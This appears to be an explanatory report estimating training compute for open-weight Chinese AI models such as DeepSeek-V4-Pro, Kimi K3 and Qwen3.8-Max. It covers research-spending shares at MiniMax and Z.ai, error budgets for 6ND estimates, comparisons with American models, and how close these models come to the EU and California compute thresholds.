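MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, its video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90 percent range of $5 million to $51 million. They say this is about 40 percent of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. They consider the estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue that year, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models.

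Without the Hailuo family, final runs' share of MiniMax's total spending falls from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, about the same as Z.ai's. The 12.2 percent is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its research in total spending. If the other models' final runs cost $17 million, as the 12.2 percent implies, adding Hailuo 02 raises the share to 16 percent at the low end of its range or 48 percent at the high end.

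Even the 12.2 percent has a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent, roughly a factor of two either way. The assumed ranges for utilization and price alone can produce a range that wide. Z.ai's 12.3 percent is therefore probably uncertain by at least a similar factor, even if the FLOP estimates for its models are accurate.

Z.ai's spending figure also covers only fees paid to outside compute providers. The company has some hardware of its own, but the prospectus doesn't list its spending on research hardware separately. Including that cost would lower the share for final runs, although Z.ai's disclosures suggest it relied mainly on outside providers.

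A fast-growing company may also have begun spending on models that will come out after the period ends. For example, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that Z.ai's research and development expenses rose 33.6 percent to 2.13 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and that the company was training its next base model when it announced these results in August. If that model comes out after September, the one-quarter shift would exclude its final run from the share but include any compute already spent on it in the total.

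The 2.13 billion yuan can't be used directly to extend the earlier study, because research and development expenses also include costs such as salaries. In the same results, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and the same total and active parameter counts as GLM-5.2, but that more reinforcement learning and training environments raised its completion rate on coding tasks by more than 50 percent. This suggests that both versions share the same pre-training, in which case their 6ND estimates are identical and miss the added reinforcement learning.

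Denain and Wu, whose newsletter article presents their own views and not necessarily Epoch's, say the main obstacle to studying more companies is getting reliable spending data. Moonshot may be the next Chinese developer to provide some. It applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) and The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. A confidential application gives outsiders no spending figures, so a comparison with MiniMax and Z.ai would have to wait for a public prospectus.

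### From a share to a multiplier

If final runs account for 22.6 percent of spending, total spending is 4.4 times spending on final runs. The corresponding multipliers are 8.1 for Z.ai and 10.4 for OpenAI. These are ratios of spending, so multiplying a 6ND estimate by a number between 4 and 10 may not give an accurate figure for development compute.

That would probably overstate the FLOP, since chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. The table shows the result if final runs achieve 23 percent utilization and all other research 10 percent.

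| Company | Multiplier for spending | Multiplier for FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MiniMax without Hailuo | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 10.4 | 5.1 |

The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, since the study has no utilization data for experiments. With a higher figure, the values in the two columns would be closer.

Applying the spending multipliers to V3 would raise its 2.788 million GPU-hours to between 12 and 29 million. DeepSeek could have supplied that many. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would provide 12 million GPU-hours in about eight months and 29 million in about 19 months. If SemiAnalysis is right that DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s, those chips could provide 29 million in two months. The range is therefore possible, but there are several reasons not to treat it as an estimate for V3.

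The shares describe a company's whole output over about a year. DeepSeek released V2, V3 and R1 between May 2024 and January 2025, so a company-wide multiplier would apply to the final runs of all three together. Dividing the research compute among individual models would require an allocation rule. DeepSeek says it had already validated V3's attention and expert designs in V2, and R1 and V3.2 later built on V3. Attributing all the research on MLA to any one of these models would understate the compute behind the others.

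The multiplier is also hard to apply to models that continue an earlier run. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 0.95 trillion additional tokens, which took 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, while the full 6ND estimate including its predecessors is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying by 8.1 gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the additional training alone and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP with the predecessors included. The study gives no reason to prefer either figure as the development compute of V3.2.

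MiniMax rents all of its research compute from cloud providers, so its bills track its use fairly closely. But SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, in which case it pays for the chips whether or not researchers are using them. A share calculated from DeepSeek's accounts would depend on how it divided those costs among research, users and High-Flyer.

A reasonable guess is that DeepSeek's total research compute in the year before V3's release was at least twice the compute of its final runs, since the lowest FLOP multiplier in the table is 2.5. The actual multiple is unknown and could be three or ten.

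### Whether followers need fewer experiments

There is also an argument that Chinese developers should have lower multipliers than OpenAI. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas to find the few that work at scale. Denain and Wu point out that a company further behind can learn which ones worked from papers, rumors or the behavior of leading models. It can also train on those models' outputs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. The company could therefore skip many experiments and devote more of its compute to final runs.

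MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits this argument, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent doesn't, and MiniMax's advantage disappears when Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are so wide.

Past cases offer some support for the idea that following is easier. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing within seven months from limited public information. The team's system scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies produced their own within months. These cases show that followers can catch up quickly, but not how many experiments they ran.

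Epoch doubts that copying saves enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. It notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, though this comes from the same data as the shares above and isn't separate evidence. Ideas also spread in both directions, since the leading companies can read DeepSeek's papers too. A follower may also have more reason to experiment with risky designs that save compute, because it loses less when a full-scale run fails than a company training much larger models would.

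DeepSeek develops more of its own methods than a typical follower. It created MLA and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and V4 introduced two new attention designs at once. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports that training often became numerically unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers with hyper-connections, an existing technique that widens the path carrying information from one layer to the next. V4 therefore uses a constrained version. The finding implies unsuccessful test runs, though the report doesn't describe them in its account of the technique. A developer that tries so many new designs could easily use a larger share of its compute for experiments than MiniMax did.

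### Rollbacks and failed runs

Training large models sometimes produces a "loss spike", a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. If the model doesn't recover, the developer can roll training back to a saved copy from before the spike. DeepSeek reports that V3's training had no irrecoverable loss spikes and needed no rollbacks. This statement covers the main run but not the earlier experiments.

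V4's training was less smooth. DeepSeek reports "notable instability challenges" and says that the spikes came back after ordinary rollbacks. It traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing of tokens to experts appeared to make worse, and found two remedies. After each short rollback, it temporarily used slightly older parameters to choose experts. It also capped some of the intermediate values inside the experts at 10 throughout training, which kept extreme values from building up.

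DeepSeek says it has no full theoretical explanation for why either remedy works. It found both by testing them in training, but does not report the total compute these tests used.

Short rollbacks add little compute. V4-Pro processed up to 94.4 million tokens per step, so repeating 1,000 steps would take 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3 percent of its pre-training. DeepSeek would have had to repeat about 35 such stretches to add 10 percent. The stated 33 trillion tokens probably exclude repeated steps, but the error for V4-Pro is likely small, since DeepSeek describes the rollbacks as short and the overall training overhead as negligible.

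If DeepSeek abandoned a run of V3's size halfway through, it would waste about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 60 times as much as one of those 1,000-step rollbacks.

DeepSeek may have had a failure of this kind in 2025. That August, the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) summarizes the report, which relied on three unnamed sources. According to them, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips, but persistent technical problems led it to switch to Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's only to run models. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the team couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. Both articles repeat the Financial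 Times, so they don't corroborate its account.

Neither article gives the number of chips or how long DeepSeek tried. If 2,000 Ascend chips each ran for 30 days at 57 trillion FLOP per second, the speed Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, they would have performed 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9 percent of V3's pre-training compute. If the chips spent most of that month crashed or waiting for repairs, they would have performed far fewer FLOP but still used up 1.4 million chip-hours.

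## Estimates compared across models, countries and legal thresholds

6ND leaves out experiments and failed runs, so its estimates cover only the pre-training behind each model's released weights. The table below compares these estimates for 14 open-weight Chinese models released between December 2024 and September 2026.

The developers reported most of the inputs. Z.ai states both N and D for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. The "A22B" in the name of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B stands for 22 billion active parameters, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 continued earlier training runs, so their rows include the tokens from those runs.

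Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have no published token totals. For Kimi K3, the table uses the range of 15.5 to 49 trillion tokens estimated earlier from comparable models. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and announced that the model activates 95 billion parameters. The table uses an assumed range of 30 to 50 trillion tokens for this model, based on the closest guide to its data, the older Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba Cloud says was trained on 36 trillion.

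| Model | Date | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | Source of inputs | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's V3 report | Confident |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Model name; Alibaba's token total | Confident |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | *Kimi K2* | Confident |
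| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | Z.ai | Confident |
| LongCat-Flash | 2025 | 27 billion (average) | 20 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 | Meituan's report | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 37 billion | 16.7 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's reports on the V3 family | Confident |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32.6 billion | 31.2 trillion | 6.1 × 10^24 | Moonshot's K2 and K2.5 reports | Confident |
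| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Z.ai | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | *DeepSeek-V4* | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | *DeepSeek-V4* | Confident |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 2026 | 18 billion | 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 | Open Source For You | Confident |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 49 trillion (assumed) | 0.97 to 3.1 × 10^25 | N from Hugging Face | Likely |
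| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 95 billion | 30 to 50 trillion (assumed) | 1.7 to 2.9 × 10^25 | N from Alibaba | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Confident |

Qwen3.8-Max would reach 10^25 training FLOP at 17.5 trillion tokens. To stay below that threshold, Alibaba would have had to train Qwen3.8-Max, its largest open model, on less than half as much data as it used for Qwen3.

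### Confidence bands

The last column applies Epoch AI's grading rules (within a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative"), but the grades don't come from its database. Epoch AI gives each record a single grade, set by the most uncertain of its training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A record is Confident if the developer reports all the inputs; otherwise, the grade depends on how far off Epoch's assumptions could be.

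The compute estimates for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are rated "Likely" because nobody outside the companies has direct evidence of the models' token totals. "Confident" would also be defensible, because a factor of 3 either way from an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for K3 covers any total from 11 to 99 trillion tokens.

No row is graded Speculative, the grade for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs. The grades are rough judgments. Epoch AI's methods guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but its list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels the same estimate "low-precision" and uses "speculative" for others.

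The bands are also too wide for comparing models with published inputs. V3's band runs from 1.1 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and overlaps V4-Pro's, which runs from 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25. Yet V4-Pro almost certainly took more compute, since DeepSeek published both inputs for both models and both are larger for V4-Pro. Comparing such models with each other or with a legal threshold requires a separate estimate of each error.

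### An error budget

The table shows how much each source of error would change the 6ND estimate. For K3, the starting estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on 33 trillion tokens.

| Source of error | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | about 1% either way | under 1% | under 1% |
| Training tokens | +1% for context extension (+3% with its attention) | 1.5% either way, from rounding | −53% to +48% |
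| Extra prediction module | +4% to +5% | +4% | unknown |
| Attention | +14% | +2% to +20% | up to about +20% |
| Post-training | under +1% | unknown, perhaps +0.3% to +3% or more | unknown, perhaps +3% to +13% |

For K3, uncertainty about the training token count, D, is larger than all other sources of uncertainty combined. For V3 and V4-Pro, D is known to within a few percent if DeepSeek's totals are right, and the biggest corrections come from operations that 6ND leaves out.

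V4-Pro's prediction module has about 1.8 billion active parameters if its layer resembles the main model's: 0.5 billion in seven experts, 0.3 billion in attention, 0.1 billion in the matrix that combines its inputs, and 0.9 billion in a second pass through the output matrix. Training these parameters on 33 trillion tokens adds 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The attention figure depends on document length. In every layer of V4-Pro, a token attends to the 128 tokens before it, which takes about 6 billion FLOP per training token, or 2 percent of 6N. Attending to compressed entries for earlier tokens adds more. If each sequence were a single long document, attention would add about 6 percent at 4,000 tokens and between 17 and 19 percent at 16,000 and 64,000. The million-token stage would add still more, but DeepSeek doesn't say how many tokens it covered. K3's figure assumes sequences of 64,000 tokens and,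 in the 24 layers that use full attention, heads about the same size as V3's.

The post-training range for V4-Pro assumes that post-training used 10 percent as much chip time as pre-training, the minimum DeepSeek gave for V3.2, at 1 to 10 percent utilization. If DeepSeek meant 10 percent of the FLOP, post-training would add more compute than this range shows. K3's range comes from the earlier illustration based on its 51 million sandboxes.

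Apart from rounding and K3's missing token total, these errors all lower the estimate. A 6ND estimate with published inputs is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though Epoch's bands extend equally far in both directions.

### Comparison with American models

Training compute estimates for open Chinese models are much smaller than those for the largest American models. The figures below come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

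| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence | Epoch's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and length of the run | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | Company comments on cost | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
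| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Assumed growth from earlier models | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time and hardware | High-precision |

V4-Pro's 6ND estimate is less than half the figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier. Grok-3 took about 47 times as much compute as V4-Pro. If Moonshot trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, K3 took about as much compute as GPT-4.

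The American figures are mostly less certain, because the companies keep the weights closed. Llama is the exception in the table, because Meta released the weights and an outsider can multiply N by D. Epoch estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It gives no number for OpenAI's o1 and o3, but lists them as above 10^25 FLOP because they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had enough hardware.

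Epoch tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by up to 5 within the 90 percent interval. The method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. Its estimate for Llama's largest model, 2.6 × 10^25, was too low. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, since they are calculated from those scores.

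No comparable estimate exists for the American models that K3 competes with. K3's model card compares it with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes parameter or token counts for them. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese capabilities gives no training compute figure even for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The gap between the two countries' newest models could therefore be larger or smaller than the older numbers suggest.

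### Chinese models that keep their weights closed

The open record also misses some of China's largest training runs. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, of which four are Chinese:

- ByteDance's Doubao-pro: 2.5 × 10^25
- Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25
- Z.ai's GLM-4: 1.2 × 10^25
- Huawei's Pangu Ultra: 1.1 × 10^25

All the estimates except GLM-4-Plus's are labeled high-precision. If the Doubao-pro estimate is right, ByteDance had trained a model with more than twice V4-Pro's compute at least nine months before V4-Pro came out. An analyst who looked only at downloadable weights would have thought that no Chinese developer had passed 10^25 FLOP by then.

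The training compute estimate for GLM-4, which Z.ai released in January 2024, is nearly twice the 6ND figure for GLM-5, released two years later. Z.ai may have saved compute by moving to a mixture-of-experts design, or the GLM-4 estimate may be too high. Without the weights, outsiders can't check GLM-4's parameter count.

Epoch adds 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max is also hard to classify. It has more than 1 trillion total parameters, and its 36 trillion training tokens would take it past 10^25 if it used more than 46 billion parameters per token.

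### Growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 2.9-fold a year for the largest Chinese language models and 4.8-fold a year for the largest from all other countries, including the United States. It selected the models that were among the ten largest in their group when released, kept the language and multimodal ones, and fitted trend lines to 49 Chinese and 60 other models. If both rates held, the ratio between the two groups' compute would grow by about two-thirds each year.

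The difference in growth rates depends on the method. When Epoch used only the largest model at each point, the rates were 3.1-fold for Chinese models and 4.2-fold for the other trend. Choosing the trend lines differently gave 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold. Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the other trend's January 2025 level at 2.9-fold growth, or a year and a half at 3.5-fold growth.

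The data stop in January 2025, before the release of every model in the first table except V3. The later models allow a crude update. From V3 to V4-Pro, compute grew 2.9-fold in 16 months, or about 2.3-fold a year. From V3 to K3, it grew between 2-fold and 4.1-fold a year, depending on K3's token total. These growth rates are compatible with Epoch's trend but can't confirm it, because they cover only open models and each compares two models.

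Chinese developers lag less in capability than in compute. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months in reasoning. By contrast, K3, the first open Chinese model that probably matched GPT-4's training compute, came 40 months after GPT-4. More efficient designs, better data and distillation could all help explain why the capability gap is smaller.

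### The EU threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 51 AI Act*, classifies models this way if they have "high impact capabilities". As the accounting firm EY (2025) explains, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level on other grounds.

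A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the provider can argue when it notifies that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk.

The legal total covers more than a 6ND estimate. The Act's recitals describe it as the computation used in activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, and list pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines likewise include synthetic data and post-training. Under that approach, DeepSeek's total for V4-Pro should include the reinforcement learning of its specialist models, since their only purpose was to improve the final model. Small test runs and abandoned models fit the description less clearly.

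Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

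Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. According to the Quinn Emanuel note, the Commission regards training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, but the best one available for now.

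In 2025, a Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement the threshold. Since then, DeepSeek has reported that V4.1-Flash's base model roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The 6ND estimate for V4.1-Flash is less than half of V4-Pro's, so a compute threshold could apply to V4-Pro but not to the newer model.

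The Commission could fix this by designating models below the threshold, but it may not do so soon. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, described an internal document that moved the criteria for designating such models down the Commission's list of priorities for the year.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the line

V4-Pro's 6ND estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is 3 × 10^23 short of the EU threshold, so an addition of about 3 percent would take it across. Any one of these would be enough:

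- 1 trillion more pre-training tokens
- 600 billion tokens of reinforcement learning or distillation, at 10 FLOP per active parameter per token
- 3 trillion tokens of synthetic data written by a model of V4-Pro's size

Six hundred billion tokens is about 14 times as many as R1-Zero generated, if its answers averaged 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists for V4, so together they could have reached that total if each generated somewhat more than R1-Zero did. DeepSeek hasn't published how many tokens they generated.

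The pre-training run probably crossed the line without any of these additions. With the recounted 48.9 billion active parameters and the prediction module's 1.8 billion, each training token took 304 billion FLOP. The 128-token attention window raises that to 310 billion:

310 billion × 33 trillion = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

If DeepSeek rounded up from 32.5 trillion tokens, the estimate is still 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. Including the compute used for attention to earlier text would raise it. The estimate assumes that the prediction module is the usual size and that DeepSeek's token count is accurate. A token count more than about 2 percent below 33 trillion could bring the estimate back under 10^25 FLOP.

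A regulator that accepted the 6ND approximation and counted only pre-training would reach the opposite conclusion. For a model this close to the threshold, the result depends on which operations the regulator counts. DeepSeek could produce a better total than any outsider because it has the training records.

Even a firm compute total wouldn't settle V4-Pro's legal status. The Act applies only if DeepSeek has placed the model on the EU market. If it does apply, a total above 10^25 would create a presumption that DeepSeek could contest, and the Commission could still designate the model if the total were lower. Neither the Commission nor DeepSeek appears to have published a classification of V4-Pro.

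The other open models are easier to classify as above or below 10^25 FLOP. GLM-5 would need 46 percent more compute to reach that threshold, and Kimi K2.5 would need 64 percent more. Attention and post-training could account for part of each gap, but probably not all of it. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max probably exceed the threshold on pre-training alone.

### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

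No open Chinese model in the table comes close to 10^26 FLOP. By 6ND, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that level, Qwen3.8-Max about 175 trillion and V4-Pro about 340 trillion. Post-training would have to use several times as much compute as pre-training to bring the total to 10^26, and nothing Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek has published suggests that it did.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. The paper projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If Chinese developers keep increasing their compute about threefold a year, an open model of K3's probable size would reach 10^26 FLOP in roughly a year and a half.

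### Why the sum is only a floor

A sum of the estimates in the first table should leave out V3 and K2, because the rows for V3.2 and K2.5 already include their training. The ten remaining models with published token totals together took about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding K3 and Qwen3.8-Max brings the total to between 7.6 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15 to 22 percent of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. This total may not show how much compute China uses for AI.

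The real total is much higher than the ten-model sum, which leaves out post-training, generated data and closed models. Doubao-pro alone would raise the sum by half. The sum also leaves out experiments, and final runs accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. Training estimates also exclude the compute used to run models for users.

Even a much longer table would miss some models. Epoch AI can record a model only after someone has revealed it, often well after training ended. Smaller models are especially easy to miss. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met the criteria for its database of notable models. Each small model adds little to a national total, but a developer may train many of them.

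At V3's utilization, the ten-model sum corresponds to about 39 million H800-hours, which 4,500 chips could supply in a year. SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek alone has access to about 50,000 chips of that generation. The sum therefore doesn't indicate how many chips China has or how heavily they are used.

Epoch classifies a model as Chinese if at least one of the organizations that developed it is headquartered in China, regardless of where the chips are. A model that a Chinese company trained on rented chips in another country would therefore count toward China's total.
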